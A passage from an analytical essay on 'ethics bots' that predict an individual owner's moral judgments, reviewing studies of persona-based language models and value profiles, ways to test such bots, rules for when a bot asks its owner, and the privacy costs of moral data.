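### Stereotypes in place of individuals

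Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins relied mostly on demographics. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic models (an average difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the model without any personal information (0.175) or those of the real people (0.252). The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The second finding is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks. Good predictions vary less than the things they predict, because the best guess stays close to the average when there is little information. With a correlation of 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers. The twins' weakness is the low correlation, and making their answers more varied wouldn't by itself raise it. The first finding has a similar problem, since two versions of the same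 model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles an inconsistent person. The charge of stereotyping does have support from another result, which is that hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views. A bot built this way would therefore make more mistakes for owners with strong political views, who are perhaps the most likely to disagree with their neighbours about what a device should do.

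Stereotyping also affects personas that researchers invent. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) assigned personas to models and had them judge people who had described their own moral dilemmas. Libertarian left-wing personas gave the most lenient verdicts and authoritarian right-wing personas the harshest. This pattern matches average differences between liberals and conservatives in surveys, so it may be useful for simulating a crowd. But a model that follows it would judge people more harshly than a forgiving conservative would.

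### Written value profiles

A prompt can't hold everything a person has written, so it helps to know how much of that information a short description can preserve. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings, such as whether online comments were toxic, and had it describe the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the rest.

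They measured how much each kind of information raised the logarithm of the probability that the second model gave to the real answers. On the four large datasets, descriptions written by the best of three models produced more than 70% of the increase that came from showing the second model the original ratings. The descriptions also helped more than demographics everywhere except on American political opinions, where knowing someone's party was very informative.

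The 70% is a share of the information the ratings provided, which may not be much. Suppose the model gives a person's real answer a probability of 50% with no information about her, 60% with her past ratings and 57% with the description. The description then preserves 72% of the information in the ratings but raises the probability by only seven percentage points.

For political opinions and toxicity, sorting people into just eight types worked about as well as giving each person a separate description. People may fall into a few camps on these subjects, or the descriptions may have captured only broad differences between them. In the second case, an ethics bot's page-long description of its owner would be no more specific than the name of the owner's type.

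One of the datasets consists of moral judgments, but Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as if it were a person giving ratings, so it doesn't test whether the method works for people's moral views. In one example, the model had to say whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. With a profile that stressed individual liberty, it gave "moral" a probability of 92%, and with a profile that stressed the collective good, it gave "immoral" 94%. Those are reasonable guesses about the two principles, but a person who believes strongly in liberty may still think that skipping a vaccine is wrong, even if she wouldn't force anyone to have one.

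Written profiles have a practical advantage because their subjects can read and correct them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values could explain the same ratings and that the first model may pick one arbitrarily. A bot's owner could spot such a mistake far more easily in a sentence than in a list of weights.

### Choosing which values to put in the prompt

Longer profiles aren't necessarily better. Peng and colleagues found that a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full 128,000 characters of questions and answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, go further and include only the values that bear on the question at hand. They start from people's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which gives each person a score *u* on each of 19 values, relative to that person's own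 average. For each new question, a language model rates how relevant each value is (*r* = 0, 0.5 or 1). The system calculates

*s* = *u* × *r*

and puts the two values with the highest *s* in the prompt, along with up to two relevant values that matter less to the person than most.

Suppose Flora scores 1.0 on protecting nature and 0.6 on not upsetting people, and both are fully relevant to the lamb stew. If no other value scores higher, the prompt will contain only these two. The selection is sensible, but the two values conflict here, and the prompt leaves out how Flora chooses between them. Her scores suggest that protecting nature should take priority, but at her grandmother's she chose not to upset people, and the questionnaire had no question about that choice.

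Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with 152 real people's profiles and 1,501 invented dilemmas. Replies based on the selected values reflected people's priorities better than replies based on the whole profile, on demographics or on no information about the person. Adding small trained modules improved the match further. Each module pushed the model towards one of the 19 values, so the researchers could reuse it for everyone and didn't need a lot of writing from each person.

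However, they measured whether the replies reflected the values in the profile, and say they aren't trying to predict what users would choose. A reply to Flora could score well by discussing both nature and courtesy, whether it recommended eating the stew or refusing it. That may be enough for an advisor, but an ethics bot has to instruct a device.

### Predicting one set of values from the others

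The Etzionis assumed that the same values guide a person in different parts of life. A recent system, *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), allows a partial check of that assumption, at least for what people say. The researchers used answers from 480 people in 12 countries to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. They divided each person's answers into 14 areas, such as religion, migration and demographics. For each area, a language model instructed to act as a specialist sociologist wrote a summary. The 14 summaries together formed the prompt for a model of that person.

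When this model filled in the survey again, it was correct 90.8% of the time. Its prompt already summarised the answers it was reproducing, so the result shows that the summaries lost little of what went into them, not that the model was a near-perfect copy of a person.

The more useful test removed a person's answers on one area of values from the prompt and had the model predict them from everything else. Accuracy then averaged 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for an earlier method that turned each answer into a separate statement. For ethical values, which include how far people think various acts are justifiable, the figures were 67.3% and 63.7%. A prediction counted as correct if it fell in the same general range as the real answer, so these figures don't measure how often the model gave the exact answer.

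The drop from about 91% to 57% suggests that knowing a person's opinions on a dozen subjects leaves much of their opinion on another undetermined. Part of the 57% also comes from the demographic summary, since the figure fell to 54.8% without it.

Accuracy was higher where people largely agreed, as on ethical values (67%), and lower where they were divided, as on the economy. The main results include no comparison with a program that always guesses each country's most common answer, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy on ethical values reflects knowledge of the individual. That accuracy ranged from about 56% in Kenya and Russia to 79% in Egypt, but the difference could be due simply to opinion being more uniform in some countries.

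Wang and colleagues also had the models debate topics such as whether a country should accept newcomers, and two other language models rated how closely they followed their profiles. The debating models scored 92 out of 100 on that topic. The real people took no part in the debates, so a model could score well even if its profile misrepresented the person.

### Tests on moral questions

In the kidney experiment, examples of a person's decisions didn't reliably help language models predict that person's other choices. Dickerson and colleagues also report that the models' own choices sometimes differed from people's. When two patients differed only in their number of dependent children, most people chose the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer. Haiku also changed its choice in 5 of 14 cases when the researchers swapped the order of the patients' descriptions,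 while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions often brought models' choices closer to people's. But the researchers trained these models to match a population, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning would capture one person's views.

Results on how well models match group opinion about everyday dilemmas are similarly mixed. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, for instance by refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. They compared the share of commenters who approved of the behaviour with the share of approving answers a model gave when asked repeatedly. For GPT models, the two shares differed by about 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when nearly all the commenters agreed and about 34 points when they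 were evenly split.

Russo and colleagues also tried personas based on traces of ordinary activity. They estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the forums where the person had posted, and put these estimates in the prompt. This is closer to the Etzionis' method than an interview is, but it didn't beat the best models without personas. It is a limited test of such data, because the researchers reduced each history to three demographic scores and discarded the rest. They also measured agreement with the crowd, so a model could reproduce a 60–40 split perfectly without identifying which side a particular commenter was on.

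Prompting the models with values that people commonly mention when discussing a dilemma's topic worked better, improving agreement with the crowd by 64%. This could help a general advice service show the range of opinion, but for an ethics bot it would again be a way to find out what other people think.

### The model's own views

When a statistical model lacks data on someone, it predicts the average of other people, but a language model predicts whatever its training has made probable, which may differ from what any group of people thinks. Developers give chat models a second stage of training, called post-training, to make them helpful and inoffensive. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a benchmark called Psych-201 on which post-training consistently made models behave less like people. Giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions for individuals.

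Other studies show which way the models lean. Peng and colleagues found that twins gave more trusting answers than their human counterparts and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less of an invasion of privacy, so a bot with the same tendency would share more of its owner's data than she wanted. In Wang and colleagues' debates about newcomers, the model without a profile was the most welcoming participant throughout. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, nearly every model blamed the person describing the dilemma more than human judges did, and GPT-4o leaned towards blame whichever persona it had.

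The models also draw on a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts into 60 values. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. If Flora's reason for eating the stew is an uncommon one, such as not wanting to embarrass her colleague in front of his father, a model is less likely to supply it unless she has written it down somewhere.

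### What this does to granularity and quantity

Language models ease the granularity problem. A bot can learn from a sentence such as "I eat what people have cooked specially for me" about an exception that would take years of dinners to detect, and it needs no special feature to store it. But this helps only with exceptions that people have put into words. People mostly explain themselves when something unusual has happened or somebody has objected, so they probably write least about the everyday choices that the Etzionis wanted to automate. Some values never came up in the ordinary chats that Yun and colleagues studied.

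Background knowledge from training lets a language model make a plausible guess about someone from a single remark, but the guess is not always an improvement. In statistical pooling, the group's influence declines at a known rate as a person's own data accumulate. There is no guarantee that the influence of a language model's training declines in the same way. Peng and colleagues describe their twins in terms of pooling, as estimates pulled too far towards the base model. More than 500 answers from each person were not enough to overcome the pull.

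Language models are good at identifying what is morally relevant about a case, such as that the host has already cooked. A bot could use one for that, and use a small statistical model to learn from its owner's decisions how much each consideration matters to her. Wojtowicz and colleagues' program, with its ten named dimensions, worked roughly like this. The kidney results also support this approach, since the models fitted to 20 decisions beat every language model that had the same 20 in its prompt. In both studies, however, the decisions were judgments of moral dilemmas that researchers had posed.

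## How to test a moral profile and when the bot should ask

A bot that combined a language model with a record of its owner's decisions could produce a plausible verdict on almost any case. To find out how often those verdicts are right, a developer has to compare them with the owner's own judgments on cases that weren't used to build her profile. The results also indicate which decisions the bot can make alone and which it should ask her about.

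### Choosing the test cases

Testing an ethics bot on data set aside at random, as developers often do with models, could produce a misleadingly high score. Suppose a woman's standing order for recycled paper appears 100 times in her shopping record. A random split would put some of these entries in the training data and others in the test, and the bot would get the test entries right by repeating what it had already seen. Training on older records and testing on later ones is fairer. If the bot will use shopping data to guide a car, the developer should train it on shopping and test it on driving.

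The correct answers can't come from her records either, because they show only what she did. The developer has to ask her before she learns what the bot predicted. Asking again a week or two later would also let the developer estimate the retest ceiling.

The test should include cases in which Flora's values conflict. A profile that lists her concern for animals and for her grandmother's feelings will pass any test that involves only one of them, even if it has their relative importance backwards. An interview study of kidney allocation, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), shows how to construct such cases. The interviewers asked each participant which facts about patients should and shouldn't count. They then chose two facts that the participant considered relevant and described two patients who differed only in those, with one fact favouring each patient.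 Participants also explained their choices, so a developer using this method could check whether a profile had the right reasons as well as the right verdict.

### What the score has to beat

A score of 80% is impressive only if simpler methods do worse. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tests a system for predicting individual people's judgments, compares it with four such methods:

- giving the majority's answer to each item
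- giving the most common answer across all items
- giving each person's own most common answer
- asking a language model that has no information about the person

The third is easy to overlook. If a man approves of helping in 17 of 20 test cases, a bot that always predicts "help" will be right 85% of the time.

An ethics bot should also have to beat a guess based on demographics alone. Otherwise, its profile may only describe people like its owner.

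Another approach is to predict the crowd's answer and the individual's departure from it separately. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which one person found a post about Canadians offensive, although the majority did not. A model that had the person's demographic details, but did not reason about them explicitly, wrongly predicted that the person would agree with the majority. A version that did reason about them predicted the answer correctly, on the grounds that a Canadian might be more sensitive to the post. This is a single example, and the same reasoning would presumably predict that every Canadian was offended. A fair test would include Canadians who didn't mind the post.

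### People who disagree with the majority

Suppose 80 of 100 people choose A in some case and 20 choose B. A bot that always says A scores 80% overall and 0% on the 20 who differ. Another bot might use personal data and reach the same overall score in a different way:

| | Right about the 80 who choose A | Right about the 20 who choose B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80% |
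| Uses personal data | 68 (85%) | 12 (60%) | 80% |

Only the second bot has learned anything about individuals. But the score for dissenters isn't enough by itself, because a bot that always said B would get 100%. It also helps to check how often the bot is right when it predicts dissent. The second bot says B for 24 people and is right about 12 of them, so when a device departs from the usual practice, there is only an even chance that its owner wants it to.

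Small tests can't measure this well. With 20 dissenters, the margin of error on the 60% is about 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 100 dissenters, and so about 500 participants.

Some apparent dissent is also inconsistency. If everyone departs from their settled answer 8% of the time, about 25 of the 100 people will choose B on a given day, but six of them normally choose A. A developer can remove most of those six by counting only people who choose B in two separate sessions.

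Language models need this kind of test because their own answers vary little. In the kidney dilemmas, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, but Dickerson and colleagues found that the models they tested did so in only 0.2% to 6% of responses. A bot built on such a model might reproduce the majority's view very well but rarely recognise an owner who disagrees with the majority.

### Checking the bot's confidence

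A bot needs to give a probability with each verdict, and the probability should match its accuracy. If it reports 95% confidence in 200 verdicts, about 190 should be right. If only 160 are, its accuracy on those cases is 80%, and it will act alone on many decisions it should have asked its owner about.

Developers sometimes estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often its answer stays the same. The kidney results suggest that this would be a mistake here, because a model that gives the same verdict sixty times in a row may be reflecting what most people think. The repetition is no evidence that Flora agrees.

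A bot's confidence can also match its accuracy without any knowledge of the individual. In the example above, a bot that predicted A for everyone with 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. The developer therefore has to check confidence together with the scores for dissenters. A single owner probably won't supply enough test cases for a separate check, so the developer will have to combine results from many owners. The combined results could hide that the bot is too confident about unusual people and too cautious about everyone else.

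### When to ask

Let *p* be the bot's confidence that its planned action is the one its owner would think right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost to her of answering a question. If the bot acts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks and her answer settles the matter, the cost is *c*. It should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

With *L* = 10 and *c* = 1, acting at 80% confidence has an expected loss of 2, so the bot should ask. At 95% the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act. The two options are equally good at 90%, or 1 − *c*/*L* in general.

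If an error is serious enough, the bot should ask even when it is nearly certain:

| Decision | Illustrative loss from an error | Confidence needed to act alone, with *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar fuels to buy | 2 | 50% |
| Whether to serve a guest meat | 10 | 90% |
| Whether to give an employer her location | 100 | 99% |

With two fuels, the bot's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so it is never worth asking about a single purchase. But she buys fuel about 40 times a year. At 90% confidence, the expected loss over the year is 40 × 0.1 × 2 = 8, so asking her once which fuel she prefers in general would be well worth it.

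The rule assumes that her answer is always right. If her answer matches her settled view only with probability *r*, asking leaves an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*L*, and the bot should ask when (*r* − *p*)*L* > *c*. With *r* at 92%, the threshold falls from 90% to 82%. A bot that is 85% confident should then act without asking, because her answer would not be reliable enough to justify interrupting her.

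Some errors also do more harm than the opposite error. Suppose the bot is 90% confident that she would share her location with an acquaintance. If wrongly sharing it does 50 units of harm and wrongly withholding it does 5, the expected harm is 5 units from sharing and 4.5 from withholding. If the bot can't reach her, it should withhold her location, even though she would probably share it. If it can reach her and asking does 1 unit of harm, asking is better than either.

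Choosing the values of *L* is itself a moral decision. If *L* measures only the owner's annoyance, the loss from wrongly passing a stranded motorist is very small, since the owner may never find out. If it includes the motorist's night in the cold, the car should ask much more often. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no such system can be fully personal, because its designers make many choices of this kind that users can't inspect.

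### Are weak bots better than none?

A car without an ethics bot still has settings, which the manufacturer or a regulator has chosen. The Etzionis argued that even a weak ethics bot would be preferable to leaving machines without moral guidance, but the actual alternatives to the bot are a public default, a short menu and asking the person directly.

We can compare them using the same 100 owners, of whom 80 want A and 20 want B. As before, an error carries a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 1. We assume that half of the 20 would use a menu to change a default they disliked. We also assume that a more cautious bot acts for 60 owners, chooses correctly for 57 of them, and asks the other 40.

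| Arrangement | Errors | Answers from owners | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public default of A | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Bot that is right 80% of the time and never asks | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Default of A with a short menu | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| A question to every owner | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bot that asks 40 owners | 3 | 40 | 70 |

The bot that never asks is no better than the default, but it is wrong for different people. The default is wrong for all 20 who want B, while the bot might be wrong for 8 of them and for 12 of those who want A. The bot would have to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than asking every owner.

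These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If a person's devices ask so many questions that each one adds a burden of 3, questioning everybody totals 300 and becomes the worst option. The short menu then has the lowest total, at 130, unless the cautious bot asks fewer people. The Etzionis were right that asking people about every setting on every device would exhaust them.

Most people leave default settings alone, as the organ donation figures for Germany and Austria suggest. This is a good objection to menus, but it also applies to a weak bot, since people who never change a default are unlikely to correct the bot either. Defaults are also public, so journalists and regulators can examine them, whereas each owner's bot would behave differently for reasons nobody else could see.

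The Etzionis' claim is most plausible where errors do little harm and people are evenly split. If 50 of 100 owners want A and the rest want B, any default is wrong for 50 of them, while a bot that is right 65% of the time would be wrong for 35. For decisions with serious consequences, a weak bot is useful mainly if it asks the owner when it is unsure.

### Asking people which considerations matter

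If a bot is going to ask questions, it can start with its owner's reasons instead of trying to infer them from her choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a method for doing this, which they illustrate with kidney transplants:

1. Ask people which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the answers to remove vague or duplicate features, and add any that ethicists consider relevant.
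3. Show the edited list to new participants and ask whether they agree with it.
4. Present pairs of patients for whom the listed features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
5. Train a model on each person's choices, test it on other choices, and revise it.

In their early surveys, nearly everyone thought that urgency and time on the waiting list should count, and the vast majority thought that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependents.

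A bot can't learn from a person's behaviour alone which factors they think should not count, so it needs to ask. A bot that learned only from Flora's meals, for example, would adopt her bias towards cows. If she says that the kind of animal shouldn't matter, the designer can exclude that feature. This may not remove the bias completely, because other features can stand in for the excluded one, as postcodes can for race.

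Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use conflicts to find the weights because people seem better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should count. The method therefore still relies on a choice model. But because people choose the features first, it needs less data than a method that searches for patterns in everything, and its results are easier to explain.

They also want to predict how people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. That would help Flora if she is mistaken about the carbon footprint of local beef. However, a prediction of what she would think can't be checked against what she currently says. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their judgments change, which would at least test the effect of ignorance.

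A bot can also ask its owner to check its conclusions. In the moral dilemma experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, some participants saw what the program had inferred from each of their 20 choices and could keep or delete each inference. This made its predictions of other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. The corrections helped most when the program had seen few choices.

In a parallel experiment with films, keeping or deleting inferences did not improve accuracy, but participants still clearly preferred the resulting description of their tastes. So an owner's approval of her moral profile is poor evidence that the bot will predict her judgments accurately.

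### Choosing the next question

Active learning means choosing questions whose answers will be as informative as possible. Suppose the longest delay a driver would accept to save a kilogram of carbon dioxide is somewhere between 0 and 16 minutes. A bot could first ask whether she would accept eight minutes. If she says yes, it could try 12 next, and if she says no, four. Each answer halves the remaining range, so four questions would locate her limit to within a minute. Random questions would take longer, because her earlier answers would already have settled many of them.

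The method depends on those earlier answers. If her limit is six minutes but she carelessly says yes to eight, a simple version will then ask only about longer delays. More sophisticated versions allow for error by treating her answers as probabilistic evidence.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined three assumptions behind active learning: that preferences stay stable, that the model has the right form, and that answers contain little noise. They simulated people answering up to 50 paired comparisons and tested the resulting models on 1,000 new comparisons. They compared two active methods with random questions. One method asked about the pair that its current model was least able to separate. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked how probable different sets of preferences were and chose the question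 expected to give the most information.

| What goes wrong | How active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change early, with five features | The Bayesian method usually recovered and did better |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, with ten features | Often similar or worse |
| The person follows if-then rules but the model adds up weights | Little or no advantage, and sometimes worse |
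| The person makes many exceptions, or uses features missing from the model | The advantage shrank or disappeared |
| Noise affects the final choice | The Bayesian method still did better |
| The weights themselves vary from question to question | Little advantage unless the variation was small |

The simulated people were much simpler than real ones, so these results identify risks without showing how common they are. But the kidney studies suggest that some people's weights vary between sessions, and active learning handles that kind of noise badly. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving less weight to early answers or allowing for exceptions in the model, but most require the designer to know which problem to expect. Mixing in some random questions would be a sensible precaution, since they would keep testing parts of the profile that the bot had treated as settled.

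Even well-chosen comparisons can miss what a person cares about. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) note that some moral priorities concern a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a mother wants her financial software to treat her two sons equally. If the bot asks which son should get $100 today, her answer depends on what each received last month. They prove that isolated comparisons can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, however many the bot asks about. To learn these priorities, the bot would have to ask about them directly.

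Comparisons also usually force people to choose. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also let participants flip a coin. But Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where nothing important favours either option, from conflict, where strong considerations favour both. A bot can choose for Flora if she doesn't care which of two fuels her car uses, but it should leave the decision to her if she is torn between a promise to her sister and a duty to a friend, because either choice may carry a serious loss.

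### What silence means

Once the bot is in use, its owner can override its decisions, and the bot may learn something about her preferences from each override without having to ask. But she will leave most of its decisions alone, which may mean that she agrees, that she didn't notice, or that she assumed the bot knew best.

Suppose the bot's decision is right with a probability of 80%, and that she would notice and correct a wrong decision 30% of the time. If she says nothing, the probability that the decision was right rises only to

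0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 85%.

If the bot repeats the decision ten times without a correction and treats each silence as separate evidence, its confidence rises to more than 99%. That is reasonable if the owner's chance of checking is independent each time. But perhaps 30% of owners check every decision and the rest never check. Ten silences then carry no more information than one, and the bot's confidence should stay at 85%. If it used the higher figure, it would stop asking because its owner wasn't paying attention.

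An override is ambiguous too. A man who thinks drivers should let others merge may stop his car from doing so when he is late, which could be a considered exception or a lapse. Owners will also mostly correct errors that inconvenience them, because they will notice when the car makes them late but probably not when it fails to help somebody else.

A better source of feedback is a random sample of the bot's decisions, including those the owner did not change. If the bot asked her about two decisions a week and she agreed with 90 of the first 100, its accuracy would be about 90%, with a margin of error of six percentage points.

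The bot should ask for the user's view before it reveals its own choice, because people may defer to it. O'Neill and colleagues worry that users will accept an assistant's recommendations without having adequate reasons of their own. If Flora eats her grandmother's chicken only because the software recommended it, she may not understand why that was right, and will be no better prepared to decide at the next dinner. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a safer order for a surgeon allocating a kidney at three in the morning. The surgeon reaches a judgment first and then consults a model trained on the surgeon's own earlier judgments. If the model's prediction differs, the surgeon has a reason to think again.

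### What more data costs

The bot would make many of its errors less often if it had more information about its owner, but that information could also harm her. O'Neill and colleagues point out that collecting, combining, storing, drawing inferences from and sharing moral data all carry risks. Other people have usually learned about a person's values piecemeal, through conversation, rumour and conduct. A bot would gather this information in one place, where a thief could use it for blackmail or a government could use it to identify dissidents. People also tend to tolerate moral disagreements less than other kinds, so someone whose values were exposed could lose friends as well as a job.

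Asking an owner about her preferences can reveal less about her than observing her does. A year of messages and location records reveals a great deal that has nothing to do with any decision the bot must make. If the bot instead asks whether her sister may see her location, she reveals one preference and knows that she is revealing it. The decision to ask should therefore take into account both the interruption and the loss of privacy from using records that could replace the question. Some answers are very sensitive, though, such as whether she thinks an affair is always wrong.

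People who never use a bot also face risks. O'Neill and colleagues note that companies could use patterns learned from users to estimate other people's moral views from whatever else is known about them. A bot owner's messages also contain her friends' opinions, which the friends did not agree to share with her software.

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a company may not be able to avoid it by collecting only purchase data and inferring beliefs from them. It is unclear which moral preferences count as philosophical beliefs, though principled vegetarianism seems a much stronger candidate than a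 liking for cleaner fuel. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation, including an exception for some sensitive data used in AI systems, so a developer would need to check the current wording.

An owner could give explicit consent to the use of her own data, but she can't consent for a friend whose views on abortion appear in her messages.
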